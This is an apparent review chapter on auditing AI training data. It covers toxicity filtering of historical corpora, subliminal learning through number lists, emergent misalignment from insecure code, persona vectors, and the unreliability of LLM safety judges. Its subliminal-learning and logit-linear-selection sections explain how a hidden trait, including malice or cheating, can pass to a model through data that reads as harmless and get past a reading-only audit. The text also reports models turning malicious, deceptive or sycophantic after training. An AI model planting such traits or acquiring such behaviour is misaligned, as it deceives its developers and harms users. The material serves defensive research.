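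On the general tests, the model trained only on pages scoring 0 did about as well as the unfiltered one, which gives little support to the team's worry that removing the other pages deprives a model of important facts. The score for recalling facts was lowest after the team added rewritten pages, though the difference was small.

Rewriting is also unsuitable for some kinds of harm. It can correct the tone of a page while keeping its information. In a paper on making a virus more dangerous, the information itself is harmful, so a faithful rewrite would be harmful too.

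### Old newspapers and Common Corpus

Deleting harmful text is a greater loss when text is scarce. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Much of it is old books and newspapers, in which racist and sexist language is often part of ordinary reporting.

The team, from the Paris company PleIAs, avoids deleting even personal details, replacing them with realistic invented ones so that a model still learns what a phone number looks like. Presidio, the detection tool, recognised only 55% to 60% of texts containing phone numbers until the team added its own patterns, which raised the figure to 85%.

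Offensive language was harder to handle, because existing tools fail on old text. For an earlier paper on the same collection, *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) ran a freely available toxicity classifier on samples. It gave a Bible passage about dietary rules a toxicity score of 0.99 out of 1. A French text about inscriptions on church bells, printed in capitals and garbled by scanning, scored 0.97. The word "bitch" appeared often in one newspaper collection, always referring to a female dog or another animal.

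The team therefore built its own classifier, Celadon, which scores a text from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A neutral description scores 0, implied bias 1, open bias 2, and active promotion of hatred or violence 3. The team had Llama 3.1 label two million passages in nine languages, then trained Celadon on about a third of them. Celadon runs about 40 times as fast as Llama.

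### About fifteen passages of human judgement

The human scores cover only about 15 passages, all from American newspapers. Arnett and colleagues used them to refine the prompt and choose the model, and say they could not afford to have people check Llama's labels. They made no comparison with human scores for French, Latin or the other languages.

The human scores aren't very reliable either. One report of a brawl involving Native Americans gets 0 for bias about origin in one list and 2 in another. The explanations for three passages discuss an outdated word for a Chinese man, but the word doesn't appear in any of the passages as printed.

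The team published both Llama's and human annotators' scores for two passages. The scores were identical on one. On the other, the brawl report, Llama gave 3 for race and 2 for violence, while the humans gave 0 for both. The team later merged race with origin, a category on which the scores for this passage differed by only one point. Two passages are far too few to estimate an error rate.

Some of the passages Llama scored were probably not historical. One, published as an example from old American newspapers, describes a terrorist who became radicalised online and recruits on social media. Another breaks off with a chatbot's refusal to continue. These passages probably came from the language model that the team used to correct scanning errors, which can rewrite badly damaged text instead of restoring it. If so, the correction step added violent text that a later step had to flag.

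Celadon's own test used Llama's labels as the reference. Celadon's accuracy ranged from 80% on violence to 98.5% on disability, but these figures overstate its reliability because most passages score 0 on most dimensions. Of the 2,565 passages that Llama gave a 3, the worst score, for race and origin, Celadon gave 64% a 3 and 21% a 0.

### Keep, warn or rewrite

The team adds up the five scores, for a maximum of 15, and applies this rule:

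| Total score | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | It stays unchanged |
| 3 from one dimension alone, or 4 to 6 | It stays, with a warning written by Llama |
| 7 or more | Llama rewrites it |

The rule removes no text. It is deliberately lenient because both Llama and Celadon can be oversensitive. A warning attached by mistake does little damage, especially since Llama's output may describe the text as harmless.

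But because the scores are added up, a text can reach 7 only if it scores on at least three dimensions. A passage that demands the killing of one ethnic group could get 3 for race and 3 for violence, for a total of 6, so it would stay in the corpus word for word with a warning beside it. A mildly prejudiced passage that touches on every dimension could score higher.

The team's examples also show that rewriting can distort a historical source. One newspaper complained that the government had a talent for "disposing of" Black politicians in a way that pleased white Republicans. In Llama's version, the government is good at "addressing the concerns of African American leaders", which is nearly the opposite. Another article criticised white Southerners who refused manual labour and left it to Black workers. Llama changed the two groups to "wealthy landowners" and "laborers", turning an account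 of racial hierarchy into one about class. If the rule had used the human scores, it would have left the second article unchanged and given the first only a warning. Training on such rewrites can teach a model false history, whereas deleting the articles would only leave a gap in the data.

### Can toxic text make a model easier to correct?

Some researchers argue for keeping toxic text as it is, or even adding more. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on the same 20 billion tokens of C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training text. The team then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives the Perspective API's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' output on one of two sets of prompts.

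| Correction | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, but any of the corrections made it the less toxic of the two. Steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the opposite way as the model writes, gave the largest improvement.

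The proposed explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than internal dimensions, so concepts share space. Li and colleagues measure how entangled a concept is by the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's. When this value is near 1, changing the model's activity along one concept's direction also changes another concept. In tiny test models, a rare concept became less entangled as the models saw more examples of it. The evidence from the larger models is weaker, since simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity recognised toxic text only about one percentage point more accurately, on average, after the model was trained with 25% 4chan data.

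The result for weak steering is hard to dismiss, because the two models lost about the same small amount of fluency. Stronger steering cut toxicity to 2.6 in the 4chan model but damaged its fluency more than the other model's. The team also reports that, under strong steering, attacks meant to force harmful answers succeeded less often on the 4chan model (38.5%) than on the other model (46%). The test used 200 attack prompts, so the difference could be due to chance.

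None of this makes a good case for leaving a corpus unfiltered. The benefit depends on correcting the model later, and someone who downloads an open model can switch steering off and get the more toxic version. The experiment also covers only abusive language. Even if a model needs to recognise insults to avoid them, it can refuse a request for a nerve agent without knowing how to make one.

Even the "clean" models had seen some toxic text, since Mendu and colleagues judged about 2% of C4 pages toxic. The best result with steering came at 10% 4chan, a larger toxic share than GPT-4o flagged in raw Common Crawl, and the benefit shrank above 10%. A developer who wanted to use this effect would still need to audit the corpus to find out how much toxic text it already contained.

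## Subliminal learning: harmful training data that reads as harmless

Developers now train language models partly on text that other language models wrote, such as the rewritten pages in *Safety Pretraining*. A model trained on such text can acquire a trait from the model that wrote it, even when no sentence refers to the trait and a model judge therefore has nothing to flag.

### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

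*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described this effect, and *Nature* published a version in 2026. In the experiments, a "teacher" model writes training data for a "student" model. The researchers told the teacher that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned the student, a copy of the same model without the owl instruction, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists.

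With GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. The team also made one teacher malicious by fine-tuning it. Training on that teacher's number lists made the student malicious too, even though the team had first removed 666 and other numbers with sinister associations.

Cloud and colleagues tried to find the trait in the data by inspecting the most frequent numbers, asking language models to classify the lists, and putting many lists into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait without training. None of these methods revealed the trait reliably.

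Later work found that students can pick up more than preferences from a teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words. A student that learned from 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions improved at counting from 27% to 44%. In another experiment, students learned from the number lists of a teacher that the team had steered to cheat at chess. These students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model. The letter-counting experiment used only the teacher's text, but the chess students had the advantage of training on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which a text corpus doesn't include.

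A student can pick up a cruder trait than its teacher had. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers told to love cats with teachers told to hate them. Students of the cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. For the colour crimson, though, the students' answers did reflect the difference between love and hate.

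### Why the two models must be related

The effect depends largely on the teacher and the student having the same starting weights. In the original experiments, training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 model did not affect a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family on answers from their letter-counting Qwen teacher, and it counted letters no better than before.

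Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason, which is easiest to follow for very small changes. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output shifts by about JΔ, where J is a matrix of how sensitive the output is to each weight. The student then takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. That step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, so its dot product with Δ is proportional to Δ·JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|², which can't be negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer, whatever the input. If the student had different starting weights, it would have a different J and the argument would fail.

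This covers a single tiny step and a teacher altered by training, so it doesn't show how much a teacher that was only given an instruction will pass on over thousands of steps. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied that case and found that an instruction to love cats acts much like steering, because it shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction. The shift makes the teacher more likely to mention cats and, through quirks of that particular model, more likely to write some numbers than others. As the student learns to imitate the numbers, it acquires a similar shift and, with it, the preference for cats. Removing the direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. A different model has different quirks, so the same numbers have no particular connection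 with cats.

Subliminal learning can also occur between unrelated models, but the effect is much weaker. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

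An auditor of synthetic data therefore needs to know which model wrote it and whether that model is related to the one being trained. The text doesn't contain this information, so developers have to record it when they generate the data. Ordinary web pages are less likely to pass on traits this way, since they come from many people and many unrelated models. All of these experiments used fine-tuning, and it is unclear how strong the effect would be during pretraining, the long first stage of training on web text.

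### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

In June 2026 a group at the University of Chicago argued that the effect is a by-product of training with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The addition is the product of two thin matrices, and the dimension they share is called the rank. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 2 × 8 × 4,000, or 64,000.

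In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen student models on 10,000 number lists at many LoRA ranks. When the teacher model preferred cats, the students named the cat in 11% of answers at rank 2, 39% at rank 8 and 1% at rank 256, compared with about 10% for the untrained model. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues also failed to produce it that way in three models.

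The effect also depended on the prompt. One group of students was trained with Qwen's default opening instruction, which begins "You are Qwen". They named the wolf in 50% of answers when tested with the same instruction but in 13% without it, not far above the untrained model's 9%. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way of transmitting behaviour.

Feng and colleagues replied in November 2026 that the pattern across ranks came from the experimental design. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. Low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted the preference most strongly. They also varied the amount of data, and with enough of it full fine-tuning worked too:

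| Trait | Training method | Number lists | Answers naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | LoRA, rank 1 | 25,800 | 87% |
| Cat | Full fine-tuning | 25,800 | 3% |
| Owl | LoRA, rank 8 | 250,000 | 100% |
| Owl | LoRA, rank 256 | 250,000 | 96% |
| Owl | Full fine-tuning | 1,000,000 | 86% |

The lists have to differ from one another. At high ranks, 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a few lists, but that as the number of lists grows, a single shift towards cats becomes the simpler way to fit the data. Low ranks also make this shift more likely because they leave little room for memorising.

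The effect doesn't require LoRA, so the claim in the Chicago paper's title is wrong, but the paper's finding about prompts still stands. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that transmitted the trait most strongly, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to typical practice. When they chose the rate at which the model best predicted unseen number lists, which is nearer to what a developer would do, the model still picked up the preference for cats at low ranks, but hardly picked up the preferences for owls and dogs.

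The dispute matters to auditors because it shows that a dataset's danger depends on how developers train on it. The same kind of list, in the same quantity, had almost no effect under one training method and a very strong effect under another. Feng and colleagues recommend that audits of synthetic data take account of how developers will use it. A trial with full fine-tuning doesn't establish that a dataset is safe to use with LoRA, or a trial on 10,000 examples that a collection of 500,000 is safe.

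### Traces that a better reader can find

Number lists are an extreme case because they contain almost no readable meaning. In a variant called phantom transfer, which Draganov and colleagues introduced in 2026, the teacher answers ordinary instructions in prose. A model judge that has been told the teacher's hidden preference then removes every answer in which it detects even a subtle sign of that preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even if they come from unrelated model families, which suggests that something readable is left in the text.

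Feng and colleagues searched the published answers of a teacher model with a preference for Catholicism, using a list of words that hint at the subject without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment". About one answer in 200 contained a listed word. They then replaced the original judge, GPT-5.1-mini, with Gemini 3.5 Flash and kept the same prompt. Gemini rejected about half of the sampled answers that contained a listed word, compared with 2% of the others. When the team generated new answers and filtered them with Gemini, student models named Catholicism about half as often at the lowest LoRA rank. That result comes from one training run, but it suggests that a better judge could prevent part of this transfer.

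Comparing whole datasets can also reveal hints too faint to notice in a single answer. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, converted answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They subtracted the embeddings of clean answers and checked which topic the difference most resembled. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.83 at identifying the hidden topic when they knew which model had written the data, and 0.46 when they didn't. This is another reason to record which model produced synthetic data.

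Making an LLM judge better at reading text probably won't be enough to detect subliminal signals in number lists. The link between a number and an animal is a property of one model's weights, so even complete knowledge of language wouldn't reveal it.

### Visible flaws with unexpected consequences

Subliminal learning is easy to confuse with emergent misalignment, in which a model learns broadly harmful behaviour from a narrow flaw that an expert could see in the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the behaviour included malicious advice and deception. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds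 that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Neither had the effect. So the same insecure code can be harmful or harmless training data depending on the user's request, and an auditor who checks only the code will miss the difference.

More careful reading could fix this kind of failure. Many language models can recognise a security hole and see whether the user asked for it. But the judge's written policy has to include this check, and neither Microsoft's five categories nor the scale in *Safety Pretraining* mentions insecure code. Before 2025, few people would have guessed that a rule about code quality could also help to keep a model from giving malicious advice. Finding other flaws like this takes training experiments as well as careful reading.

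### Data that is harmful only in aggregate

A model can learn a stereotype from a corpus in which every document is unobjectionable, for example if nearly every story makes the surgeon a man and the nurse a woman. A judge that reads the stories one at a time will pass them all, however good it is. The remedy is to count how often such patterns occur across the corpus, as Dodge and colleagues did for dialects in C4.

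Counting obvious features isn't always enough. In logit-linear selection, an experiment that Feng and colleagues repeated, researchers select examples only from existing text, according to how a model with a hidden preference scores them. A student model trained on the selected examples acquires the preference.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, extended this to lists of uniformly random numbers that no teacher had influenced. They changed which animal a model named as its favourite by leaving chosen numbers out of the training signal. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between random seeds for the same model. Their note is preliminary, but it attributes the effect entirely to which numbers were selected.

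An audit decides which documents a model will learn from, so a model judge with an unnoticed preference might in principle pass it on through the documents it keeps. This is speculation, because the examples in these experiments were chosen for their effect, whereas a judge filtering for hate or private information applies a rule unrelated to that effect. Someone who wanted to plant a trait deliberately could use such effects to get past an audit that consists only of reading documents.

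### Persona vectors

If the harm depends on how a model reacts to its data, an auditor can examine the reaction. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, do this for character traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. (This is a different Chen from the lead author of Anthropic's weapons filter.)

Researchers build a persona vector from a short description of a trait. A language model uses the description to write instructions that encourage the trait, others that discourage it, and questions likely to bring it out. The researchers then run the model they want to protect under both kinds of instruction and record its internal activity while it answers the questions. The persona vector is the average activity under the encouraging instructions minus the average under the discouraging ones.

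To screen a dataset of prompts and answers, they run each training answer through the model and measure how far its activity points along the persona vector. They then do the same for the answer that the model would have given by itself. The score for the dataset is the average difference:

ΔP = average of [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)] · v

Here a is the model's average internal activity over an answer and v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. If a training answer scores 3 along the vector and the model's own answer scores 1, the example contributes 2. The subtraction matters because a model learns little from an example that matches what it already does. A mildly flattering answer that the model would not have given is therefore a stronger warning than a hostile one that it would have given anyway.

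This score predicted how strongly models showed a trait after training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used it to pick examples from real chat logs, and the highest-scoring ones instilled the trait more strongly than random ones did. After a model judge removed every example that visibly showed the trait, the remaining high-scoring examples still raised it. These included requests for romantic role-play, which raised sycophancy, and answers to vague questions, which encouraged the model to make things up. The researchers suggest using the score and a model judge together.

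A judge given a policy on answering vague questions could find many of the remaining examples, so the comparison doesn't prove that no reader could catch them. The persona vector helps by showing an auditor that such a policy is needed. But the auditor has to name the trait in advance, and generating the model's own answer to every prompt takes a lot of compute. The method also fits conversations better than web pages, which have no prompt to answer.

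Persona vectors might also help find subliminal data. Blank and colleagues found that number lists from a cat-loving teacher model push a student model's internal activity slightly but consistently in the direction associated with cats. An auditor would still have to think of testing for a preference for cats.

Two newer methods try to avoid that guess. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search for a written instruction that changes a model roughly as training on the data would. A language model then reads the instruction and makes five guesses about the trait. Any correct guess counts as a success, which makes this a lenient test. Amjith and colleagues instead examine a student after training, by working out which words its changed weights favour. This identified the trait of nearly every student they trained, across 35 animals, colours,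 patterns, art styles and objects. A developer could train a small, disposable LoRA adapter on a suspect dataset and inspect it this way before training a larger model on the data.

### Goodfire's data debugging

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, applies a similar idea to preference data in *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026). Each example in such data has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better, and training makes answers like the better one more likely. Before training, the researchers run the dataset through a model and record which concepts the model computes for each example. They use these records to predict which behaviours training will strengthen or weaken, then trace each prediction back to the examples responsible. Goodfire reports an R² of 0.9, meaning the predictions account for 90% of the variation in what the model goes on to learn.

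The main test used Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs for training the Olmo models. Ai2, which develops Olmo, points out that its open training pipeline let Goodfire measure the effect of each change against official versions of the model. Training on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced this partly to pairs in which a harmful request was framed as fiction and the preferred answer complied. Correcting for these pairs kept the performance gains and avoided the loss of safety.

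The trained model also supplied many more web links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. It praised users for nonsensical questions about physics, although general tests had shown no rise in sycophancy. It complied with requests for stories in which characters kill the fish in a pond by passing gas, which the original model would have declined. Goodfire could only partly suppress the invented links and could not fully remove the flattery about physics.

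Goodfire claims that its method has an important advantage over having a language model read the data, because the language model has to guess what another model will learn from the data, while Goodfire's method measures it. The reasoning is sound, but Goodfire's announcement, which also advertises a product built on the method, does not directly compare the method with a model judge. Many of the examples Goodfire found are also easy to recognise by reading, such as a preferred answer that helps with a disguised harmful request, or a story about dead fish. The difficulty is knowing what to look for among 260,000 pairs.

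The same limit applies to Goodfire's check with a planted fault. Goodfire added mentions of goblins to some of the answers, and the trained model then brought up goblins in about half of its responses, even in unrelated contexts. The method found the fault and removed its effect, but a keyword search could also have found the goblins because they were mentioned in the text. A harder test would plant a trait through number lists, which contain no words to search for.

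## Tests of model judges: unstable verdicts, bias and human disagreement

A model judge can also misjudge obvious harm, and its verdict can depend on details unrelated to harm. Researchers test for this by changing such a detail, for example the text's style or the wording of the instructions, and counting how many verdicts change. Most of these tests use chatbots' replies, because developers use judges more often to check chatbots than to check training documents.

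### Same content, different style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four open models built to judge safety. They took 100 chatbot replies, half of them harmful, and had another language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. To check that the rewriting had not changed how harmful the replies were, they had people label the new versions without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time.

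The table gives the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful replies that a judge missed, or 100% minus its recall.

| Judge | Original | List | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The test included only 50 harmful replies. HarmBench's judge did worst, missing 12 more of them when they were rewritten as stories than in their original form. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harmful replies in story form, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones, up from 12%. Deliberate attacks can do much more damage, and one made a judge miss every harmful reply.

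These exact figures won't apply to a web corpus, and newer judges may do better. The general problem probably remains, because web pages vary far more in style than a chatbot's replies do, so an auditor who measures recall on forum posts can't assume the same recall on short stories.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models which of two chatbot replies was safer. In one test the replies gave the same answer, but one first apologized for being unable to answer, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the version with the apology, and that version's wins minus its losses came to 97% of all comparisons. The figure for GPT-4o was 83%. Cohere's Command R favored the version without the apology by 49%, and the apology had almost no effect on the larger Command R Plus.

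The effects were smaller in a more realistic test that compared replies from different chatbots. Adding the apology to one chatbot's replies changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the replies changed it by up to 29. These are changes in preference, so they don't translate into false positive or false negative rates. The judges that agreed best with people were not reliably the hardest to mislead. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, did better than most single judges but was still sensitive to apologies and order.

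Order doesn't matter when an auditor judges one document at a time. An apology might still affect the verdict, because chatbots usually apologise when they refuse, and a judge can learn to treat the apology itself as a sign of safety. A web page that gives instructions for a crime under the heading "for educational purposes only" could seem safer to a judge in the same way, though the experiment did not include such pages.

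### Rewording the instructions

Microsoft's audit showed that a prompt can work well on one model and badly on another. Rewording the prompt can also change the results on a single model. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that all defined harm the same way. Claude then used each prompt to judge six chatbots' replies to 400 harmful requests. It called 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful under the most lenient prompt and 37.5% under the strictest.

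Some of the prompts told Claude to assess a reply claim by claim, and others told it to assess the reply as a whole. Some also gave it the role of an expert. Neither choice made much difference on average, and most of the variation came from ordinary phrasing. For example, prompts that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" produced stricter verdicts than those that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator", although their wording differed in other ways too.

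Most of the overall change came from requests about copyright, which made up a quarter of the total. The share of replies judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points for copyright and by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. It is hard to decide whether paraphrasing a copyrighted text does harm, and the prompts did not settle the question. The smaller changes could still matter in an audit. For chemical and biological weapons, the share varied by 4.3 points around an average of 5.5%, so at least 75% more replies must have been flagged with the strictest prompt than with the most lenient one.

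Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which prompt's verdicts were right. An auditor with a labelled sample can test several wordings on it and see which errors each one produces.

### Does the judge follow the policy?

Model judges are attractive mainly because the auditor can write the policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges would follow a policy that differs from the usual idea of safety. One altered policy declared every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another declared even neutral information on sensitive subjects unsafe. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on users' requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese to follow the new policies, but they changed about 5%.

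The judges were also about as accurate without a policy as with the researchers' standard one. This suggests that they were applying a notion of safety learned in training, which happened to match the standard policy. So a high score on an ordinary safety test doesn't show that a judge used the policy in its prompt.

Most of the judges could follow an unfamiliar rule that had nothing to do with safety. When the policy prohibited only ball sports, they made no mistakes on requests about sport. But the Claude models and one other judge got between 15% and 45% of the answers wrong when the requests were harmful in the ordinary sense, which the ball-sports rule allowed. The judges made more than twice as many of the changes that the altered safety policies required when the prompt asked them to sort texts into classes 1 and 2 and never mentioned safety.

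The conflict between a written rule and a learned one probably matters more for training data than for chatbots. A corpus policy often departs from chatbot rules, for instance by keeping a graphic war memoir or removing code with security holes. Alloula and colleagues tested requests, not documents, but the conflict would be the same. An auditor can check for it by including test cases where the two rules give different verdicts.

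Reasoning before answering seems to help models apply a changed policy. *LPG* (2026) removed from each policy only the rule that a text had broken, so that the text became acceptable. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. Shuffling the rules, which should not affect the verdicts, changed between 11% and 20% of them.

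gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about a supplied policy by design, but long policies still give it trouble. According to *SafePyramid* (2026), it does much better when it receives one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out, than when it has to search the whole policy. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model got every label right on 46.3% of texts when it had to apply several policies at once. The general-purpose GPT-5 managed 43.2%. This is a strict measure, since a judge that is right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only about 47% of the time.

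OpenAI also warns that the model's reasoning can include invented material that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model applied the auditor's policy.

### Running the same judge twice

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, but identical inputs still sometimes get different answers. This happens because servers process requests in varying batches, and tiny numerical differences can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied.

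Several experiments have measured how often this happens. The table combines results from *Safer or Luckier?*, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) and *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026).

| Judge | What it judged | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Which of two chatbot replies is safer | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | Which of two chatbot replies is safer | 3.1% |
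| GPT-4.1-mini | General questions | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Which of two chatbot replies is better | 6.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Whether a news comment is toxic | 2.4% |

The experiments counted changes in slightly different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little. The last row is the most relevant to an audit because it concerns single pieces of real web text. Haiku flagged about 22% of the comments. If half of the changes were from flagged to unflagged, about one flag in 18 would disappear on a second run.

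When a model judge's verdict changes between runs, the case is usually a close one. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 of 50 comparisons, and the overall winner never changed. This noise hardly affects an estimate of how much of a corpus is toxic, but it can determine what happens to a borderline page.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) reports similar figures for nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts, on average, when the researchers repeated the question, added a random string to the instructions or swapped the order of two arguments. The researchers had picked texts likely to leave judges uncertain, so the rate on ordinary pages should be lower. Among the warning signs that take little compute, disagreement within a panel of several models was the best indicator of an unstable verdict. An auditor could use it to choose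 pages for human review.

The probability that a model assigns to its answer may be a poor guide to which cases are close, at least when the model reasons before answering. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) describes a test of gpt-oss-safeguard on instructions to household robots. The model's scores were so close to 1 that the threshold lay within a hundred-millionth of 1, and some verdicts changed between runs. The researchers ran the model three times and took the majority verdict. The reasoning had probably already determined the answer, so the model gave the final token a probability near 1 even in close cases.

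One instruction explained that a cat sits on the stove every evening and would burn her paws, then asked the robot to turn the stove on. No run flagged it or any other instruction of that kind. The threshold was very strict, and the policies came from chatbot moderation, which may not cover harm to cats. Still, recognizing the harm requires combining ordinary facts, as in the post about Marta.

### Long documents

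Judges often miss a harmful passage when harmless text surrounds it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful requests and chatbot replies in Wikipedia text and gave the result to 15 safety judges. Average recall fell by about 50 points as the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words.

| Judge | Recall at 256 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 81% | 69% |
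| PolyGuard | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 26% | 15% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |

In a control test, the researchers filled the input with copies of the harmful passage instead of Wikipedia text. Average recall fell from 85% to 68% as the text got longer, compared with 76% to 25% with Wikipedia text. So length causes some of the drop, but most of it occurs because the harmful passage is a small share of the text. The models' internal attention to the harmful passage also shrank as the amount of harmless text grew, which fits this explanation.

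A real document rarely jumps from an encyclopedia article to a request for a weapon and back, and a document that promotes harm often does so throughout. The test therefore gives little evidence of how judges handle typical harmful pages. It more closely resembles a long forum thread with one dangerous post, or a book containing one private letter. gpt-oss-safeguard still performed well at the length of most web pages, so the choice of judge matters a great deal.

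Splitting a document into pieces helps the judge find a harmful passage, but it also creates more chances for false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its mistakes are independent, a harmless document of 32 pieces has a 1 − 0.99³² = 27.5% chance of at least one wrong flag. An auditor who deletes a whole document for one flagged piece, as O'Brien and colleagues did, therefore needs a false-alarm rate per piece much lower than the rate they would accept per document.

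Models can also flag too much when they judge very short texts. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small models single sentences from social media. Llama 3 flagged 71% of the sentences in a hate-speech collection where people had flagged 38%. When the models had to pick out the harmful sentences from a longer input, the number they picked was closer to the true number, but they missed more of the harmful sentences as the input grew. The inputs were random mixtures of sentences, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are only a rough guide to how larger judges handle real pages.

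### When the judge gives no verdict

Sometimes a model refuses to process a text or answers in a form the auditor's software can't read. At a length of 32,768 words, WildGuard failed to give a readable answer about 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 4.6% of Zhang's judgements. If the software keeps every document without a verdict, it will miss every harmful one the model failed to judge.

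Leaving such documents out of a test can also distort the results. Yue and Vance dropped 198 comment threads from their sample because Claude Sonnet 5.5 had given no usable answer to at least one comment in each. The human raters judged 9% of the comments in those threads toxic, compared with 7.5% in the rest of the sample. The difference is small, but it suggests that judges may fail more often on the text an auditor most needs to check.

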